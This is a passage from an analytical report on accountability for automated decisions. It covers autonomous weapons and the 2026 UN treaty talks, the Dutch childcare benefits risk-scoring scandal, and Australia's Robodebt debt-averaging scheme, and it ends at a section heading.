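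Here a person has judged the truck to be military and chosen it as the target. The drone then computes its own flight path and identifies the truck in each new video frame. If it loses the truck and locks on to a passing bus, it attacks something nobody chose. Once the link has failed, the pilot cannot correct the mistake, or call off the attack if the men in the truck climb out with their hands up.

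*Ukrainian AI attack drones may be killing without human oversight* (Hambling, 2023, New Scientist) reported a claim by the Ukrainian company Saker that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had attacked without an operator on a small scale. In that mode, a person chooses the area and the types of object, and the software chooses the individual vehicle. As the manufacturer, Saker had an interest in making the drone sound capable.

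Reporting from 2026 describes wider use of autonomous weapons but seldom establishes who chose a given target. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and adds that their levels of autonomy differ. The Turkish news site Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. Wreckage doesn't show whether a pilot or a program picked the target, so an investigator would need the drone's log or the operator's testimony.

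### The disputed attack in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya published a passage that many newspapers took to describe the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon. The passage covered fighting in the spring of 2020, when the Tripoli government's forces drove back the troops of rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, its programming let it attack without a data connection to an operator.

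The panel did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or anyone killed in such an attack. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone attacks only after an operator presses a button. If an operator marked a truck before the link failed, the Kargu-2 was following a target a person had chosen, as Ukrainian tracking drones do. But if the operator sent it to search a road, the drone itself selected which truck to hit, and perhaps which men. The passage is good evidence that a weapon with this capability was in Libya in 2020, but weak evidence that anyone used it autonomously.

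### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander who releases a weapon for one hour over a patch of sea that holds only enemy warships has used judgement, even though he doesn't know which ship it will hit. Doing the same over a town would be much harder to defend as appropriate. The directive sets no general level of judgement and leaves the people who design, review and use each weapon to decide what is appropriate.

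Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming fire. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

Because the directive is an internal order, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress has mainly asked to be kept informed. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires notice of changes to the directive, the 2025 act requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of waivers. These requirements could help Congress notice if the Pentagon lowers its standard, but they do not prevent the Pentagon from lowering it.

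Under the directive, a weapon is "semi-autonomous" only if it is intended to engage no targets except those an operator has selected. The Ukrainian tracking drone fits that description because the pilot has marked the truck.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners want a stricter standard. Article 36, a British group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Under this standard, a person's control counts only if they understand the weapon and the surroundings well enough, and have enough time and influence, to make a real decision. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without such control.

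One difficulty is deciding when people must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the Geneva expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked governments whether people must exercise it while the weapon selects and engages a target, or whether doing so beforehand is sometimes enough. Only the second rule would let a commander leave a weapon to select and engage targets over the sea for an hour.

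The draft under discussion in March 2026 required "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. By September, delegates were discussing "control and human judgment", without the words "context appropriate". Campaigners had noticed the trend. The UN disarmament office's page on the talks (UNODA, 2026) lists a side event that week whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

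The choice between "meaningful" and "appropriate" matters less than the campaigners suggest, since governments could argue just as easily over either word. But it could affect a court's decision. A state can claim that very little judgement was appropriate in a fast battle, though it would find it harder to claim that a person who knew nothing about the target had meaningful control.

### The Red Cross proposal

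The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for prohibitions as well as a general standard of control. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest.

The expert group's July draft already covered much of the first ban. It prohibited autonomous weapons if people could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law of war requires. But it did not ban targeting people, and the chair had dropped an earlier limit on the kinds of object such weapons could attack. The ICRC asked for both the ban and the limit in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Its wording would forbid any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

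The ICRC's main reason is that a soldier's legal status can change in a second. An attacker may not kill someone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of breaking that rule. It also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons and that criminals and armed groups would obtain them.

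The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank seldom becomes a civilian vehicle between a weapon's launch and its arrival. Other objects become targets only through their use, location or purpose, and can stop being targets. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The school in Minab had undergone a similar change years before the American strike, although people, not an autonomous weapon, selected it.

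This rule would let a Scout search for tanks but not for infantry. Armies would lose a useful capability, because much of the fighting in Ukraine is against small groups of soldiers on foot. That helps to explain why the proposal failed to win general agreement.

### What the experts agreed in September

In den Bosch's group had 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Its task was to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so that opponents of a treaty could take part without conceding that there should be one.

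With two days of talks left, the chair circulated a revised report and explained his cuts, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He removed one paragraph, which the Austrian delegate said had dealt with manufacturing among other things, because of its verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. In another paragraph, he replaced a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon with a duty to ensure that it can be understood. An army could meet the new duty by providing a good manual, even if its operators had not read it.

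The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. A few hours earlier, according to another automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch read out his understanding of the definition of an autonomous weapon. He said it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished targets that people have picked, such as one particular enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the system picks. On his reading, a weapon that can choose within a class meets the definition.

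On this reading, a drone that can only follow the truck its pilot marked would seem not to be an autonomous weapon, but one that can search for trucks would be, even on days when a pilot marks every truck. The second drone could be classified differently under the American directive, which defines semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do. A software update could also turn a tracking drone into an autonomous weapon without changing its appearance.

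Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, joined the consensus conditionally. Its delegate said the text created no new obligations, did not require constant direct human control and should not become the basis of a treaty. Austria had the opposite complaint. A week later its delegate said a few governments had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and the result was well below Austria's expectations, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting. France nevertheless said the text contained clear prohibitions, measures to reduce risk and provisions on accountability.

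### The conference in November

By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in the same month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC warned in a joint appeal that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", which they defined as machines targeting humans autonomously. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument.

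Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the review conference open formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

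The CCW works by consensus, so one party can block a decision or prevent a meeting from being held formally. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how, two years earlier, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers, so the whole annual meeting took place informally. In 2026, Russian procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal sessions, according to diplomats cited in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference never carried out its review of the convention and its existing protocols.

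The final talks lasted until after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, as delegates argued for hours over a few words. The delegates gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group is to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, and in 2028 to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the parties would decide at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture.

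The mandate has advanced modestly, from formulating elements of an instrument to developing the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse, according to *ΟΗΕ* (2026) on the Greek site InfoCom. That seems fair. The governments that blocked a treaty this year will have the same veto in 2028.

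### Would a treaty help?

Russia's delegate argued in September that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that nobody had given convincing reasons for additional bans, and that states should decide for themselves how to keep control. He also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. That is possible in some settings, and supporters of regulation have partly conceded it. In UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, states recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances.

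The existing rules bind anyone who releases an autonomous weapon, but they do not settle how much a commander must know about where, when and whom it will strike. Austria warned that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation. If an army may decide that its precautions are adequate when it lets a weapon search a town unsupervised for an hour, a prosecutor has little to judge that decision against. A treaty could set a standard, such as a limit on the area or duration of an attack, or a duty to keep records that allow investigators to trace what the weapon did. The July draft included a traceability requirement.

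States also have reason to set rules early. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other organisations, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states to act before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent, since states agreed to ban those weapons before armies depended on them. In Ukraine, armies may already depend on drones.

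India's delegate wanted more time for deliberation and pointed out that states face different security situations. A country with a stronger neighbour will hesitate to give up a weapon that the neighbour keeps. Compliance is also hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from examining a drone whether its software can search for targets. Several European states have recently left the treaty banning landmines because they feel threatened by Russia, so a government that fears invasion may abandon even a binding agreement.

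These objections weigh more against a general ban than against the ICRC's narrower proposal, which would leave armies free to attack tanks, radars and warships autonomously. Even with these objections, a treaty could still be useful. States can violate the chemical weapons ban too, but it gives other states a reason to investigate and punish them.

Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots has named it as an alternative, and the ICRC has urged governments to act on the October vote. The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution called for an instrument, which need not be binding, and only about 100 states have asked for binding rules. Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join a treaty made there. South Africa wants negotiations but advised against leaving the CCW because the military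 powers take part in it. But those powers can prolong the CCW talks without agreeing to a treaty, and after more than a decade it is reasonable for the other states to consider going ahead without them.

### Systems outside the definition

Even the treaty that campaigners want would not cover most of the software that armies are known to have used in Gaza and Iran. In 2024, governments were working with the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which Article 36 (2024) welcomed. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target. This broader phrase could include targeting software on a distant server if it is linked directly to an armed drone, but it does not include decision-support systems.

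| System | Who picks the individual target | An autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that can only follow a truck its pilot marked | Pilot | Probably not |
| Drone that can search an area for trucks | Software | Yes |
| Lavender in Gaza | Software proposes, an officer approves | No |
| Maven in Iran | Software recommends, people approve | No |

An officer who approves a name from Lavender in 20 seconds may know less about the target than a Ukrainian pilot who watches a truck for five minutes and then loses the link.

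The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems gives armies a way around any future rules. Suppose a treaty required a strict review of every weapon that can select its own targets. A government could add a button to such a weapon and order a soldier to press it each time the software proposes a target. If the weapon could not fire until the soldier pressed the button, the treaty would not cover it, even if the soldier never refused. To close this gap, the negotiators would have to specify what the soldier must know and how much time he must have before he presses it, and apply those rules to decision-support systems as well.

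## The Dutch tax authority and the childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, most of them on low incomes, of defrauding the childcare benefit scheme, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The authority stopped payments and demanded repayment of money parents had already spent on childcare. A self-learning risk-scoring model selected some of the files for officials to review. The officials had far longer than the 20 seconds an Israeli officer said he spent on a name from Lavender, and the parents could appeal to a court. Official inquiries have since documented the model in detail, but people still disagree about how much of the harm it caused.

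Childcare benefit refunds part of what parents pay a registered nursery or childminder. About 583,000 households received it in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The benefits office (Toeslagen), which was then part of the tax authority, paid in advance, checked later and reclaimed what it thought it had overpaid. Criminals exploited this by bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses and keeping the benefits claimed in their names, a scheme that became known as the "Bulgarian fraud". The case strengthened a political focus on fraud that had been growing since 2011.

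### How the model chose files

From April 2013 to November 2019, the model helped choose which applications for childcare and rent benefit an official would check before the monthly payment. The junior finance minister responsible for benefits described it in a November 2021 letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Each month the model gave every draft decision a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The office sent its reviewers as many of the highest-scoring files as they had time to check, so a parent's chance of a check depended partly on staffing and on other applicants' scores.

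Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that reviewers had found correct or incorrect. The weight of each feature changed as staff added new examples, including files the model had selected and some that staff had picked at random.

The training data labelled an application "incorrect" if a reviewer had said so, and reviewers were applying the law very strictly. No statistical method could remove this flaw. The state secretary admitted that the office had wrongly corrected benefits after failing to record documents properly. Such files presumably went into the training data as applicants' errors. If so, the model partly learned to find people likely to have trouble with the office's paperwork.

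The indicators for childcare benefit included income, age, number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, debts to the benefits office, the type of childcare and its distance from the home. The ministry's published list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, also includes how often the applicant had moved house or changed payment method. For rent benefit, one indicator was whether the rent was divisible by ten, since a round figure might be a guess rather than the amount in the contract.

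### How nationality entered the score

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. A person with both a Dutch and a Moroccan passport counted as Dutch. The office had included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found more mistakes in applications from foreign nationals. As the model received more correct applications from foreign nationals, the indicator lost its predictive value. The office removed it for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for rent benefit after April 2019.

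Another indicator measured how long ago the applicant's citizen service number became active. The office wrote in its documentation that the purpose was to find out how long somebody had been in the Netherlands, according to the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the ministry sent to parliament in April 2022. A model can therefore disadvantage recent immigrants even if nobody enters their nationality.

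The analysis compared everyone who received the benefit with the recipients whom the model selected and officials then checked. The table shows averages for childcare benefit unless otherwise noted. The figures on the child's address come from a ministry annex, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

| | Selected applicants | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
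| No Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Years since citizen number became active (median) | 2 | 28 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Child not registered at applicant's address | 9% | 1% |

The last two rows bear on whether the applicant was entitled to the money, because the benefit is for parents who work or have another daytime occupation, and a child usually lives with the parent who claims. The first four mainly describe what kind of person was applying. From the first row, one can estimate how much likelier a foreign national was to be selected than a Dutch citizen:

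(21% ÷ 4%) ÷ (79% ÷ 96%) ≈ 6.4

Foreign nationals were therefore about six times as likely to be selected. The nationality indicator did not cause all of this difference, since foreign nationals may also have had lower incomes or been single more often. The ministry attributes the pattern partly to demography, because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and can run up the largest debts. This helps explain the table's second row but not its first.

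### What the reviewer saw

The state secretary wrote that reviewers did not know why the model had selected a file or what score it had received. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked the applicant for documents.

Hiding the score prevents reviewers from deferring to it. But reviewers who know only that a file was selected for checking can't tell where the mistake might be, and may ask for everything. The reviewers also could not easily notice that the model had selected someone partly for her nationality. The people who ran the model evaluated its technical performance and yield, but the state secretary conceded that the office had not thought enough about the model's purpose or its output as a whole.

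Her successor had to qualify this account in April 2022, telling parliament in a letter that a screening team had added the scores to its own assessments of suspected abuse (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). The team could share that information with fraud investigators and with the staff who reviewed applications by hand, so some officials may have seen a score after all, though the letter does not give a number.

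### From a flag to a demand for the full sum

The following example of how a check could end is invented. A single mother from Poland, who has lived in the Netherlands for two years, earns €15,000 a year. Her nursery charges €12,000, of which the benefit covers €11,000, and she is supposed to pay the remaining €1,000. She gets longer shifts at work and applies for more hours of childcare.

The change causes the model to score her file, and the score is high. The office keeps paying her existing benefit but withholds the increase. If this had been her first application, she could have waited months for any money. A reviewer asks for her contract, invoices and bank statements. The documents she sends show that she has paid only €800 of her own €1,000.

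Reviewers at the time could treat the whole application as unjustified if a small part of the parent's contribution was missing, according to a second letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), dated 8 December. The office stops her benefit and demands the full €11,000. If it had reduced the benefit in proportion to the unpaid part of the bill, she would have owed far less:

€11,000 × (€200 ÷ €12,000) ≈ €183

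She cannot pay €11,000 at once, so she asks for a repayment plan based on her income. Because the debt is so large, the office labels her as having acted with intent or gross negligence and refuses. Parents in this position could end up below the subsistence minimum, and the tax authority sometimes refused to take part in voluntary debt restructuring. A tax official who later reads her file may conclude that she committed fraud, although her only mistake was not paying €200.

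The tax authority could demand repayment of all the childcare benefit, but it usually demanded less. The average recovery was 45% in the selected files studied by the finance ministry in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024).

Many parents lost the benefit without sending in any evidence. The same study examined 100 childcare claims that officials had stopped after the model selected them. In 88 of them, the applicant had not fully answered the first letter, and the office had sent a reminder in only six. In some procedures the office stopped the benefit on the day it sent the reminder, although the law required it to wait until the reminder's deadline had passed.

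### The rules, the labels and the courts

In the Polish mother's case, the model only sent her file to a reviewer. It played no part in reading her bank statements, deciding that €200 mattered or setting the size of the debt. Officials applied the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, whether or not the model had selected the file.

Staff also applied the label of intent or gross negligence, sometimes using a crude rule. The state secretary admitted that they often gave too little justification for it, or applied it too quickly once a debt exceeded a certain amount. The 2024 study found that the label followed 3,085 of the model's 26,054 childcare selections, about 12%, but fewer than 1% of its rent selections. The study suggests that the debt threshold may explain the difference.

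The office also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Staff entered reports of suspected fraud in it by hand. They also added about half of the people on the blacklist to a watch list, and every application from those people then went to a reviewer, often for years. Nobody has been able to explain why only some people on the blacklist were added to the watch list. FSV had no automatic connection to the model, but in 2013 the developers had used checked cases from FSV's predecessor as training examples. The tax authority switched FSV off in February 2020.

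A special fraud team investigated childcare providers and could then have all their customers checked. One such investigation, of a childminding agency in 2014, led to 47 appeals to the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases. Of the first 30 appeals it decided on their merits, the court agreed with the tax authority in 25 and with the parent in five. For years, until October 2019, the court accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, so the right to appeal was of little use to parents.

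The model selected nearly 93,000 applications for the two benefits, but these led to only 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. In the study's sample of 600 childcare files, 67 people objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to object, so this success rate does not mean that two-thirds of all decisions were wrong. Still, so many reversals should have worried the office.

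### What the investigations established

In 2017 the national ombudsman called the office's approach disproportionately harsh. That year the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this answer was partly wrong and partly incomplete.

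In July 2020 the data protection authority reported three unlawful uses of nationality. The office had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens without needing them, and had used nationality as an indicator in the model and in investigations of organised fraud. The authority called the last two uses discriminatory. It fined the finance minister in December 2021, and in a letter that month the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) repeated that the ministry accepted the authority's conclusions. In 2022 the authority fined the ministry again, over the blacklist.

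The Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, a parliamentary committee, questioned ministers and officials under oath and reported its findings in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020), the committee's chairman said that these ministers and officials had had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. According to the tax publisher Nextens, the report found that the cabinet, two ministries, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself had all failed.

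The model received little public attention until October 2021, when Amnesty International published a study of it, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Amnesty argued that racial profiling was part of the model's design, because it gave foreign nationals higher risk scores, as Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported. Within weeks, parliament had obtained the ministry's description of the model and more than seventy documents.

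The term "racial profiling" fits some of the evidence better than the rest. The nationality indicator put a Swede at a disadvantage but not a Dutch citizen of Turkish descent. Dutch citizens with migrant parents could be affected by other indicators that correlate with origin, or by the fraud investigations, in which staff asked for second nationalities. The authority's finding of discrimination by nationality is narrower and easier to prove.

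A later parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht*, in February 2024. It found that some of the model's indicators had no statistical relevance, that nobody had corrected the model for bias, and that the office had distributed unlawfully processed data and scores. The inquiry also criticised the way staff confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud when using the model, which the office had built to find applications likely to contain errors. The distinction matters for the Polish mother because a suspected error should lead to a phone call and suspected fraud to an investigation.

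### How much of the harm came from the model

Between 60% and 70% of the applications that the model selected ended in a reduced or stopped benefit, which made the model fairly precise by the office's standard. But that standard counted an unpaid €200 or a missing invoice as grounds for withdrawing the whole benefit, so the figure does not measure how many people had claimed money they were not entitled to. With a fairer definition of an error, the same selections might have looked much less successful.

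Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. The ministry's figures support the view that its part was small. Of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected for either benefit, about 5,500 are recognised victims. If "tens of thousands" of victims means at least 20,000, the model selected at most about a quarter of them, and some of those may have been harmed by a different check. The model also ran only on provisional awards, and the office made other corrections without it after the end of the year.

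The ministry's 2024 study is the most direct attempt to isolate the model's effect. Officials examined 1,200 files that the model had selected and 1,200 from other checks. For childcare, the comparison group was people whom the office had checked because they received a large benefit. After excluding files chosen because the applicant was a recognised victim, officials found 146 recognised victims among 500 people selected by the model and 145 among 500 in the comparison group. They found no sign that reviewers had treated the model's selections more harshly. The one notable difference was how often staff applied a mark that sent all of a person's later applications to a reviewer. They applied it in 39% of the childcare files the model had selected and in 31% of the others.

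This is fairly strong evidence that a check was about equally dangerous however a parent was selected. It is weaker evidence about the model as a whole. The benefits office's own staff did the coding, although two outside professors reviewed the method. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. More importantly, the study examined what happened after selection and expressly did not assess whether the model had been right to select anyone. A single mother with a low income might never have been checked if the model had not picked her.

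If the office had picked files at random, its reviewers could have checked as many people, but fewer of those people would have been poor, single or foreign. The reviewers would probably also have found fewer errors and so sent fewer demands. The model probably increased the harm somewhat, and it certainly affected who suffered it. The law and officials' interpretation of it made the harm severe. If the Polish mother had owed only €183, being selected would not have ruined her, though it would still have been discriminatory if it depended on her nationality.

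The ministry has moved towards this view. In December 2021, the state secretary wrote that applicants with the highest scores had a greater chance of a large correction because officials applied the law too strictly. Four months later, her successor said the office should never have used the model in this form.

### Resignation, prosecution and compensation

Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, four weeks after the committee's report. A general election was already due in March. Rutte's party won it, and he led the next government. In a debate four days after the resignation, a member of parliament objected to blaming everything on one man and said that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021). The objection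 is a fair reading of a report that criticised so many institutions, but it also shows how the problem of many hands can protect each person involved.

The finance ministry itself reported possible crimes by the tax authority to prosecutors in 2020, but in January 2021 they decided not to open a criminal investigation. The tax authority is part of the state, which is immune from prosecution in such cases, and the prosecutors saw no grounds to pursue individual officials. Administrative fines were still possible, but a ministry pays fines with public money, so the officials responsible would pay nothing.

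Compensation has reached more people than any other remedy. In its response to the committee, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), the cabinet introduced a flat payment that parents could receive quickly. This spares parents a long dispute over evidence, which is how many of them got into trouble, but it overpays some and does not cover the losses of others. A separate agency assesses claims from parents harmed by the system's harshness or by institutional bias. It also compensates parents whom the model had selected if they meet these conditions. By 2025 the operation had cost billions of euros and was still unfinished.

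Money cannot repair some of the damage. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), by the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, examined what happened to children taken into care from affected families. It describes lasting effects, including damaged relationships with their parents.

People the model selected who do not qualify as victims are in a weaker position. Some of them waited months for money because an unlawful indicator had raised their score. In 2022 the ministry began considering whether to compensate people for the use of the model itself, and by December 2024 it had not decided.

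The benefits office says it will never use the old model again, but that it cannot check every application by hand. By the end of 2024 it was testing a new selection model for rent benefit, alongside an assessment of the model's effects on human rights. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* on NL Times, a Dutch news site. In 2020 Dutch judges had already stopped the government from using SyRI, a separate system for detecting welfare fraud.

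## Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula, not machine learning, to calculate from tax office records how much it had supposedly overpaid people on benefits, then demanded the money back. Unlike the Dutch model, which only selected files for officials to check, the Australian formula also produced the debt. Few automated state decisions have led to such thorough inquiries into the people behind them. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in July 2023. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) made findings on six named people, including a former prime minister.

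The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, and paid benefits through its agency Centrelink. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit law and policy.

### How averaging turns a correct claim into a debt

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job and lawfully claims benefit for the next 13. He correctly reports that he now earns nothing. The tax office has a record of his income for the whole year, A$26,000, and the formula spreads it evenly:

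A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit claimed | None | Full |

He now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefit. To put a figure on the debt, assume some simple, invented rules: the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000 he would lose A$450 of it, so the supposed overpayment is:

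13 × A$450 = A$5,850

With the 10% penalty that Human Services added to many debts, the bill comes to A$6,435, although he owes nothing. The formula also understates his income for the fortnights he worked, but that does not help him because he claimed no benefit then.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on the website Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits do not. Students are one example, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Exact dates from employers would have prevented some of the errors. If the man's employer had reported the 13 fortnights he worked, the software would have divided by 13 and found no debt, but employers could report the whole financial year instead.

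Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. Staff had occasionally used averaging before, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been steady. Human Services had reason to know that averaging was unreliable without such evidence. In 2014 its own analysis showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The summary does not give the size of the differences.

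### From a mismatch to a demand

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years. Its officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, looking for an explanation, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, requiring the employer to supply pay details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year. According to the royal commission report's overview, which a law blog reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of that saving depended on keeping staff out of the process.

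The recipient now had to disprove the debt. Human Services gave people an annual income figure and told them to go online to confirm or correct it. The software averaged the figure if they didn't respond, and could also average it if they confirmed it. The man in the example would have recognised A$26,000 as his income for the year and confirmed it, with no warning that his honest answer would produce a debt.

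To avoid a debt based on averaged income, people needed payslips, sometimes from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Staff had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online, and many letters went to addresses former recipients had left long ago. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of recipients did not respond. By 27 January 2017, Human Services had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

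The department said that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, a term the department rejected. The 80% included wrong debts that recipients could not disprove, so neither figure shows how many of these worse errors there were.

In January 2017, a whistle-blower complained that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection on the website of the campaign group Self Employed Australia. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, then introduced a manual step before staff could use averaging to calculate a debt. This put a human in the loop, but an officer who applied the formula as instructed still produced an unlawful debt. The scheme's first version, in 2015,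 had also relied on staff.

### Collectors and seized tax refunds

Human Services could collect debts without a court judgment. It withheld part of each payment from people still on benefits who did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days. A Senate committee noted that a private creditor would generally have to prove such a debt or go to court. The department could collect from former recipients by garnishee notice, which orders a third party to hand over money that belongs or is due to the debtor. It sent these notices to the tax office to take refunds and to banks to take savings, and software generated the vast majority of them. The department could also ban some debtors from leaving the country.

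The government passed other debts to private collectors. Between 2015 and 2021 it paid three firms A$11,609,795, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*. The firms worked on commission, so they earned more when they recovered more. The Royal Commission saw a conflict between that incentive and the firms' duty to treat people properly.

The New Daily (2023) reported that one firm sent a man named Cauzzo six letters and called him 13 times in the weeks before he died by suicide. Human Services had learned in 2015 that he suffered from depression and had thought about suicide, but nobody had marked him as vulnerable in his record. By July 2017, Tudge knew of at least two suicides in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review of it.

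### Five years of legal warnings

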